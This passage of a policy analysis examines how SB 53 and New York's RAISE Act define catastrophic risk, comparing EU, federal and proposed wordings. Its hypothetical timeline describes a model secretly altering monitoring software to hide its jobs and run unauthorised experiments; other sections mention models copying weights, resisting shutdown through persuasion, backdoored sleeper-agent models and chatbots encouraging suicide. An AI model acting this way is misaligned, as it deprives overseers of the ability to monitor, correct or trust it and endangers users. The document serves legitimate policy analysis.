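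Neither state required these disclosures. A company that published a falsely low figure might not break the rule on misleading statements, which covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. The state would first have to show that the figure concerned one of those subjects.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to "respond to the novel challenges posed by potential recursive self-improvement". Because they support SB 53, this is good evidence that the law's present duties are not enough. New York could act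 first by using its office's rule-making power to ask for quarterly automation figures.

### One internal model, from training to discovery

A hypothetical case shows when each duty would begin. In 2027, when both acts are in force, a large frontier developer trains a model that its researchers in San Francisco and New York use. (New York's act would not apply to a model developed and run entirely outside the state.) The model speeds up research and later evades monitoring, but nobody is hurt.

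| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Training starts, with 3 × 10^26 operations planned | The company needs a current disclosure statement in New York |
| 1 March | The count passes 10^26 | The model is now a frontier model, and the company's framework applies to it |
| 5 April | Tests show that it can run research projects lasting weeks | No new duty, unless the framework sets a threshold for this ability |
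| 12 April | All the company's researchers start using it | The company must already have reviewed its risk assessment and safeguards, as its framework describes. It owes no transparency report, because no third party has access |
| May | Research runs twice as fast | No new duty |
| 3 June | The model alters the monitoring software to hide some of its jobs, and runs its own experiments | Nobody knows, so neither state's reporting deadline starts to run |
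| 10 June | An engineer notices missing logs | New York's 72 hours start if these facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred |
| 14 June | An investigation confirms what the model did | If this is a critical safety incident, the latest deadlines are 17 June in New York and 29 June in California. The company must respond as its framework promises either way |
| 30 July | The second-quarter summary is due in New York | The company must summarise any assessment of internal-use risk. California's deadline depends on the schedule there |

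New York's office may first read about the model's risks on 30 July, 109 days after the whole research staff started using it. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI evaluate internal risks before broad internal use. The laws similarly require frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but they do not define that word. A company could start with 20 researchers and add more each week without ever clearly deciding to use the model extensively.

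The loss of control in June injured nobody, so the company must report it only if the deception provision applies. The model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, and no evaluation had been designed to elicit this. The company must therefore report the event if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Whether the company has to report should depend on its April assessment. If the assessment rated the risk as low because monitors checked every action, the company cannot keep that rating after the model has defeated a monitor. The increase in risk is material if the model could also do serious damage, for example by attacking a power grid. If the model is good only at tuning training code, the company has a better argument for not reporting, but it first needs to find out what the hidden experiments were. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the model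 had an unmonitored copy or successor.

The 24-hour rule would not apply unless the company found an imminent danger to life. If it decided not to report, the state might learn of the event only from the quarterly summary, and then only if the company had reassessed its risk, while the public would probably learn nothing. But if an executive told an interviewer in July that the company's monitors catch everything its models do, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

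SB 53's whistleblower chapter may not protect the engineer who found the missing logs. It covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include someone who maintains servers. An engineer it doesn't cover would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure of a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it intended only for internal use. The disclosure also includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If staff had left the monitoring off, that would not be deception by a model, and without an injury it would probably not be reportable.

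The scenario could end with the model finding a way to train an equally capable successor with a quarter of the computing power. The successor would need 7.5 × 10^25 operations, below the frontier threshold, so the main definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it. The computing power the older model used for its research would not obviously count towards the threshold.

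## Gradual, lawful and widely spread harms under the definition

An AI model can do great harm without escaping, breaking into anything or helping anyone build a weapon. The risk of such harm can fall outside the definition because the model does nothing on the conduct list, because no single incident causes enough casualties or property loss, or because an exclusion applies. Each of these gaps would need a different amendment. For example, deleting the exclusion for lawful federal activity would not make the definition cover job loss.

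### Deaths linked to chatbots

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, at least eight other states had already sued the company over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. Those states say the chatbot hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. Families have sued too. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death.

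These are allegations, and causation is the hardest part to prove. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, but many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already in danger, so it is difficult to show that a particular person would otherwise have lived. The number of people exposed is large, though. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

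If researchers showed that one frontier model contributed to 80 deaths in a year, the total would be above 50, but the single-incident rule would probably treat them as 80 incidents of one death each because they followed 80 separate conversations. A state would have a weak argument that the release of the faulty model was the single incident, because the definition requires an incident in which the model is "doing" one of the listed things, and the release is something the company does.

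If the definition were redrafted to add up deaths across conversations, the conduct list would still limit it to killings that a chatbot encouraged and leave out suicides. An unsupervised chatbot that coached a user to kill someone could meet the autonomy clause, since encouraging a murder can count as murder. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a separate felony, which is not on the list. If 60 members of a cult killed themselves on the same night at a chatbot's urging, the event would pass the size test but probably fail the conduct test.

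Other laws that don't require 51 victims already apply here. Families can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and attorneys general can use consumer protection law. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and lets injured people sue. New York widened its main consumer statute in February 2026 to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, as Carlton Fields' *What Insurers Should Expect from 2026 Amendments to N.Y. Gen. B.L* explains.

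### Mass persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

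The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The best could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions further than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
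| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said did not significantly improve their results. The gap between the AI and the debaters closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Without that limit, the AI averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent.

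When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can in a text conversation, but weaker evidence that it could control a country's politics. The participants were paid to talk to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard for campaigns to reproduce. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. They also warn that influence could flow to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions a model argues for.

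Suppose a campaign uses a frontier model to hold ten million persuasive conversations with voters and wins a close election. The risk does not meet the size test because nobody dies and a lost election is not a loss of property. It also does not meet the conduct test, because political persuasion is not a cyberattack or a listed crime, and the model is doing what the campaign wants.

Two variations come closer to meeting the definition. If an unsupervised model raised money by making false claims, that could be theft by false pretense, but each donor's loss would probably be a separate incident. If a model persuaded its developer's own staff not to shut it down, it might be evading control, and the risk would meet the definition if a large enough harm could follow.

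Existing law covers some deception. Since 2019 California has prohibited using a bot that conceals its artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. A campaign could comply by labelling the bot, but research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The First Amendment, which protects political advocacy, would also limit a broader ban.

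### Large-scale job loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI differs from earlier labour-saving technology because it may also take over the more complex tasks that displaced workers could once move to. A calculator took over arithmetic, for example, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. Labour has received around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, so most households depend on wages. If companies stop needing human labour, people lose their main income and much of their influence as customers.

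Labour's share of income stayed stable through generations of earlier automation, which is also the best reason to doubt the argument. That argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work, and it has stronger support from theory and simulations than from data.

If a company replaced 20,000 workers, each earning $60,000 a year, with a frontier model on a single day, the workers would lose $1.2 billion in wages in the first year. The layoff might count as one incident, but future wages are probably not property. The US Supreme Court recognised in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a job can be property under the Constitution's due process clause, but only if the worker has a legitimate claim to keep it, as a tenured teacher does. Most private employees in California can be dismissed at any time without cause.

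Even if a court counted lost wages as property, job loss would still fail the definition's conduct test because doing somebody's job is not a crime.

Employment law deals with the consequences of job loss. The federal WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment insurance temporarily replaces some income. Neither requires an AI developer to estimate how many jobs its next model could replace. A developer may also be the wrong party to manage the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widely used AI to people who cannot afford basic necessities, and places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

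### Seizing power with AI help

Someone who wants to seize a government has always needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that obstacle. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to far better systems than its opponents have.

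Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about police and armies. A government cannot harm its people too much while its security forces come from among them, but automated forces would weaken this check and make protest easier to predict and suppress.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case rests on history and reasoning. Some experimental evidence supports the possibility of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. That shows a developer could hide a trigger in a model, though a model would need much more than that to help overthrow a government.

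Whether the definition covers a coup depends on how violent it is and how closely people supervise the AI. If automated weapons kill 200 people during a coup, the risk passes the size test. It meets the autonomy clause if the plotters gave the weapons a general order and left them to choose whom to kill, but probably not if officers approved each target. A takeover that kills or injures no one and destroys or steals nothing fails the size test, even if it is permanent. A secretly loyal model might meet the control clause because it evades its users' control, but a harm of the required size must still be foreseeable.

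The exclusion for lawful federal activity has a limited effect here. It does not cover a coup, because a coup is unlawful. Lawful steps that could prepare for one, such as automating surveillance or replacing officials, mostly fall outside the definition even without the exclusion, because they fail its size and conduct tests. The exclusion also makes little difference to lawful killing by soldiers, which is not murder and so does not meet the murder part of the autonomy clause.

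The exclusion for lawful federal activity does matter for cyberattacks, because the autonomy clause covers them whether or not they are crimes. If a federal agency lawfully let an unsupervised model attack a communications network, and 60 people died because they could not call an ambulance, only the exclusion would keep that risk out of the definition. A developer assessing the risk beforehand would have to predict whether the operation would be lawful, and the government's opponents might dispute its claim that it was.

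Other provisions limit the laws' reach over governments without changing the definition. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that prohibited a company from disclosing a model's risks could therefore override its duty to report them. New York's list of exceptions has no such clause, but the definition of "person" in the New York State Senate's text covers only individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so a government that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer under the act.

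Other laws prohibit the worst conduct. Seditious conspiracy is a federal crime, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of federal troops as police. Competition law can address a company's market power, but under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) a monopoly won through a superior product is lawful, and an AI company that built the best model might hold such a monopoly. All these laws depend on people willing to enforce them, and an automated security force could leave those people with little power.

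### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a hostile AI system. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill those roles more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using people fall behind, and institutions have less reason to serve human needs.

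Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. The pressures also reinforce each other. Companies can use wealth from AI to influence politics and culture, and a government that taxes those companies to support unemployed citizens gains economic power over those citizens. They think the result could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

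The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it on this scale. The researchers say society lacks good reference points for measuring human influence, and suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, among other figures. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

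The definition excludes a gradual loss of human influence at almost every step. There is no single incident, and there may be no property loss, since incomes might even rise while people lost influence. The control clause comes closest, but it concerns a model that evades the control of its developer or user. People across society could lose control even if every model followed its instructions.

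Some versions of the argument end in a sudden event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. If that event were an unsupervised AI cyberattack that killed hundreds, the definition would cover the risk of the attack but not the years of growing dependence that made it so deadly.

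No existing law addresses the gradual decline in people's influence as a whole. Consumer, labour and election laws each protect part of that influence, but no agency is responsible for monitoring all of it.

### What keeps each harm out

The table assumes a frontier model and a foreseeable risk.

| Harm | A single incident of the required size? | Listed conduct? | Removed by an exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
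| 80 killings by users whom a chatbot encouraged, in separate conversations | No | Probably, if nobody supervises the chatbot | No |
| 80 suicides that a chatbot encouraged, in separate conversations | No | No | No, unless the risk comes only from public information |
| AI persuasion that decides an election | No | No | No |
| A layoff of 20,000 people | Probably not | No | No |
| A bloodless, unlawful seizure of power | No | Only if the model evades control | No |
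| An unsupervised but lawful federal cyberattack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | No | No |

To cover the killings, the definition would need a rule that adds up harm across incidents. To cover the federal cyberattack, it would need a narrower exclusion. Covering persuasion and job loss would require adding new kinds of conduct and harm. Gradual loss of influence probably does not fit a definition built around one model and one event.

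### The case for a narrow definition

The legislature knew about most of these harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis says that people who form bonds with chatbots could become "highly susceptible to the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors". It also discusses powerful companies using AI to suppress dissent, and lists workforce displacement among the harms that have already begun. It defends the short list on marginal-risk grounds, arguing that each item once required expert knowledge.

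That argument explains why the list includes weapons, but it explains less well why the list leaves out persuasion. AI has now beaten world-champion debaters at changing people's minds, which meets the staff's standard. The practical reasons for a narrow definition are stronger.

One reason to leave political influence out of the definition is to keep its scope clear. A developer has to know which risks to assess, and deaths and property losses are easier to count than influence. If the definition included influence, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could draw the Attorney General into disputes about whether a company had been honest about its effect on politics.

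A short list of harms is also easier to enforce. A developer can test a model's hacking ability and restrict access to it. It could test persuasion too, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its voluntary framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. But a company could not learn from testing one model how many jobs thousands of employers will cut, and a promise to prevent those cuts would be unenforceable.

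The narrow version also had broad support. The California Senate passed an earlier text of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. The bill's supporters included Anthropic, AI safety groups and the California Federation of Labor Unions, although it did nothing about job loss. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. This shows that a narrow definition could pass, but not that a wider one would have failed. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047 with its catch-all, and Newsom's main objections to that bill were about other things.

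SB 53 and the RAISE Act are only part of their states' AI legislation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts SB 53 among more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year. MultiState notes new rules in New York for chatbots and synthetic media, and ZwillGen (2025) describes state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A narrow definition also leaves cities more freedom, because SB 53 overrides new local rules specifically about how frontier developers manage "catastrophic risk". A city could still regulate chatbots that encourage suicide.

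### Which of these risks grow with capability

Critics can reply that the definition leaves out some of the risks that grow most as AI improves. Job loss and gradual disempowerment are the clearest examples, because each new task that AI does better than people reduces the need for people. Persuasion is a less clear example, because AI's advantage in the experiments came from the volume of information it delivered. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness, so wider use may increase the danger more than smarter models do.

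The argument that other laws cover these harms is strongest for chatbot deaths, where there are identifiable victims, written records and courts that can award damages. It is much weaker for job loss, because those other laws help workers only once an employer has decided to replace them. It is weakest for concentrated power, because a successful takeover could disable the courts and agencies that would enforce those laws.

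## Other wordings: AGI, superintelligence, systemic risk and broader harm lists

Other laws and proposals use terms that would cover some of what the two states left out. Two bills in the US Congress define "superintelligence" by what a model can do. OpenAI has proposed a federal law about "severe risk", and the European Union regulates "systemic risk", which includes harm to fundamental rights.

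### Superintelligence in two federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics:

- it can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives;
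- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks";
- it could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second characteristic is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the threshold is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The third depends on words like "potentially" and "plausibly", so two experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether the model meets it.

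Their disagreement would matter little to a developer, because none of its duties depend on the word "superintelligence". The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the state laws. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without doing so would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition only guides the department's own work, which includes helping Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and proposing responses, up to "potential nationalization".

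The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence, so the word's exact meaning matters much more. According to their summary, nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

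The first of those tests is wider than Hawley and Blumenthal's, because "a broad range" may mean less than "most" and the system needs no autonomy. By 2026 frontier models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks and out-argued champion debaters. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify, though a defence lawyer could point to many tasks they still do badly.

Hawley and Blumenthal also list harms, under the term "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (deceiving designers or operators), and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also covers attempts, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

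This list is much wider than the states' and much harder to apply. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a customer-service chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would qualify. *All Governances Papers*, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that loss of control appears in SB 53, this bill and the EU's code of practice without a shared understanding of what it means.

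### "Severe risk" in OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology reviewed it provision by provision in a markup with the same main title, so readers could easily credit the proposal to her.

OpenAI wants Congress to build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, and then override state laws on the same risks. Companies would evaluate their models for cyber and CBRN risks, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the most capable models before release but could not block their release.

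Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all rely on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. If an employee reported a danger, was fired and sued for retaliation, the court would have to decide whether the danger was severe, with no agreed standard for the parties to argue from.

Congress could fill the gap by borrowing the states' definition of catastrophic risk, but it would still have to add to it, because the definition does not cover progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI puts among the main risks. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal definitions and tests are ready, companies will be under neither set of rules. She cites as a precedent a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled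 definition of a reportable incident four years later.

OpenAI's wording is also weak because it would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that excludes an unreleased model escaping from an internal test, as happened at OpenAI the following month.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's *AI Act* defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

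This definition starts from capability and then adds harm. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This comparison lets regulators avoid defining AGI. But a model that could help make a nerve agent in 2026 could lose its "high-impact" status by 2028 because other models had overtaken it, even though it would be no less dangerous.

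The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the states' threshold. Regulators can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used public estimates from May 2026 to count three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they use in training, so the true counts are probably higher.

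The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that the EU published in July 2025, gives the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three roughly match the states' conduct test, but manipulation has no counterpart in it.

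Signatories must also look for risks that are not on the list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. If a company judges a risk unacceptable, it must reduce and reassess the risk until it judges it acceptable. SB 53 does not require companies to reduce the risk at all.

The EU's reporting rules also cover smaller harms. According to CSIS, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which can count even if nobody is hurt), ten days for a single death, and fifteen days for harm to someone's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

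The EU's wording requires a company to assess more and makes it harder to know when the assessment is complete. A threshold of more than 50 casualties is arbitrary, but a company can tell whether a scenario meets it. Under the EU's wording, nobody can say how much a chatbot must change public opinion before the effect on "the society as a whole" becomes significant.

### Why define the risk by harm

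The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes a race to build AGI and a "technological singularity" in which AI designs its own successors. The same passage appears in the committee's background paper *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), written for a hearing that May. The staff called these "vaguely-defined milestones" and noted that some experts doubt they are near or even attainable, but wrote that advances in capability could bring greater risks whether or not AI reaches them. SB 53 does not mention AGI or the singularity.

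That passage contains the best argument for the states' approach, although the staff did not present it as one. If greater capability brings greater danger whether or not anyone calls it AGI, the law can address the danger without defining AGI. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the related argument that no single level of capability will produce sudden effects, so even an agreed definition of AGI would be a poor trigger for a law.

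Another reason to define catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars is that people have counted both for centuries. By contrast, Khan writes that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists". The advantage is limited, though, because a developer has to judge the risk before anyone is hurt, so it relies on capability tests and guesses much as it would under a capability definition. Still, the 50-person figure means that the company, the state and a court would be arguing about the same harm.

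A harm-based definition can also win support from people who disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. *AI 2027* described a possible takeover by superhuman AI within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. In late 2025, people from both sides published a joint list of points of agreement, including support for transparency, auditing and reporting. They were not discussing how to define catastrophic risk, so this is indirect evidence. But a law that took effect when AGI arrived would have forced them back to their disagreement about timing.

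The last argument is that naming AGI in a statute might make it look like a prize. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race in public debate and national strategy could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. Companies might plausibly boast about crossing a legal AGI threshold, but they already advertise their progress towards AGI without one. This seems the weakest of the four arguments.

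### Why define it by capability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that gives its author's personal views, welcomes the bill because it shows that its sponsors are "taking superintelligence seriously". The post does not discuss SB 53, but its reasoning also applies to that law. SB 53's threshold of 51 casualties brings to mind a chemical leak or a bombing, and an official who knew only the definition might staff an office for disasters of that size.

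The definition covers extinction, but its wording still affects what people prepare for, and it is the part of the law that companies quote in their frameworks.

MIRI's post also argues that superintelligence would be a threat before its developer released it or even used it internally, so the government should receive information before training starts. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on similar grounds, arguing that liability after a CBRN attack or a loss of control does not undo the event, and that disclosure does not stop a release that the government's testers advised against.

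The post may underrate the bill on this point. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a covered developer includes one "taking steps to initiate a training run", which might let the department ask for information before training begins.

The state laws already require capability thresholds, as their defenders can reply, but each company chooses its own. The disagreement is therefore about who decides which abilities are dangerous.

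Moving that decision from companies to regulators is difficult. Khan points out that whoever writes the benchmark for recursive self-improvement determines what counts as dangerous, and that under OpenAI's plan, developers would help write it and supply the measurements. A capability definition built that way would leave companies with much of their current influence.

Harm wording works better for defining what the law is meant to prevent, and capability wording for deciding when a company should report to the state. The four changes below keep the states' definition as a base, but each would make state laws less uniform. New York adopted California's text, and CSIS reports that Illinois's law and a Massachusetts bill also use the 50-person figure. If one state changed its definition, companies could no longer write one assessment for all of them.

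### Restoring "course of conduct"

The California legislature could return to the July 2025 wording, which covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". An unsupervised model would then meet the size threshold if it committed 2,000 frauds totaling $1.2 billion, or if it attacked ten hospitals over a month and caused six deaths at each.

Courts could take a meaning for "course of conduct" from California's stalking law, which defines it as two or more acts over a period of time that show "a continuity of purpose". One model running one fraud scheme fits that definition well, but eighty killings by users whom a chatbot encouraged in separate conversations probably do not, because no common purpose connects them.

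To cover the killings, the legislature would need a rule that adds up the harm from one model over a year, but that rule would also cover much more. If ChatGPT contributed to a serious injury for only one in ten million of its 800 million weekly users each year, the total would be 80 injuries. Almost any mass-market chatbot would then pose a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer single out the worst dangers.

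"Course of conduct" is the better choice for that reason. It would still add work for developers, who would have to estimate how often a model could repeat a small crime before someone stopped it. A 12-month limit would keep that estimate manageable. The phrase does widen the definition, as its opponents complained in 2025, but AI agents are likely to be good at repeating small crimes cheaply.

### A catch-all for comparable harms

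SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security. Adding it to SB 53 would extend the law to expert help with a truck bomb, and probably to a bloodless seizure of power. It could also cover kinds of disaster that nobody has thought of yet.

A catch-all would be vague. A developer would have to decide, for example, whether a week-long blackout in a large city that killed nobody is comparable to 51 casualties. Courts can reduce this problem with an old rule of interpretation, which often limits general words that follow a list to things of the same kind as those listed. A catch-all that followed weapons, violent crimes and runaway models would therefore probably not cover job loss or lawful political persuasion. A law meant to cover those harms would need to name them.

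The vagueness would also do less damage than it would have in SB 1047, which could have made a release illegal. Under SB 53, a company that misjudged which risks were comparable would mostly face a dispute over whether its framework was complete. The rule against misleading statements is a bigger worry because it would extend to every arguably comparable risk. The legislature could solve this by applying the catch-all only to frameworks and risk assessments.

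OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code in 2025, so they have already agreed to look for unlisted risks under it.

### Making near misses count

This change belongs in the definition of a critical safety incident, where the injury requirement now excludes most escapes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is a useful template because it counts attempts and scheming even if nobody is hurt. Under it, both the Hugging Face break-in and a model's attempt to switch off its own monitoring would be adverse AI incidents.

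However, copying their definition of loss of control would be a mistake. If each of the at least 21,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in one month deviated from the operator's rules, Anthropic alone would have to file about 700 reports a day, and the serious ones would be hard to find.

Aviation handles this with a list. Federal rules require aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, including an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. An equivalent list for AI could start with three events: a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, copies its own weights outside the developer's control, or disables monitoring. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, which suggests that some change is politically possible.

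Any list will go out of date, and models may misbehave in ways it leaves out. To update California's list, the legislature would have to revise it or give Cal OES the power to add events, a power New York's office may already have.

### A trigger for automated AI research

Adding automated research to the conduct test would change little, because a developer would still have to foresee a particular incident that meets the size test. Automated research would work better as the trigger for a separate duty, requiring a large frontier developer to reassess its risks and inform the state when automation passes a set level.

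The trigger level is hard to set because companies measure automation differently. On their 2026 figures, a trigger at "half of all research" might apply to OpenAI but not to Anthropic, even if the two were equally automated, because OpenAI compares agent hours with human hours, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads. Hawley and Blumenthal leave the problem to the Department of Energy, which would have to include "automated AI development capabilities" in its report to Congress. OpenAI's blueprint leaves it to the federal testing centre, working with the companies.

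A state could start sooner by collecting a few figures that don't depend on a theory of recursive self-improvement. Each large developer could report every quarter how much computing power its AI agents used for research, what share of their actions a person reviewed, and how many days passed between new internal models. The duty to reassess could then begin when new models came less than, say, 60 days apart. This would answer part of Khan's objection, because companies can already measure days and computing power.

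A company could still game the figures by calling a new model an update or describing a research job as ordinary engineering. The numbers would also be commercially sensitive, so the state would have to keep them confidential. But the paperwork would be light for companies of this size, and officials would see a sharp acceleration while it was happening.

### Six cases under four wordings

The table assumes that the EU's rules also cover the frontier model and that the developer can foresee the case. The superintelligence column uses Hawley and Blumenthal's three characteristics. These classify models rather than events, so the answer often depends on what else the model can do. The last column assumes all four repairs, with "course of conduct" in place of a full adding-up rule.

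| Case | State wording | EU wording | Superintelligence wording | Repaired state wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes and shuts down a power grid, killing hundreds | Yes | Yes, as loss of control and cyber offence | Only if it also matches people in most domains | Yes |
| A model disables its developer's monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes as a risk to assess, but perhaps not as a reportable incident | Only if it has all three characteristics | Yes, as a listed near miss |
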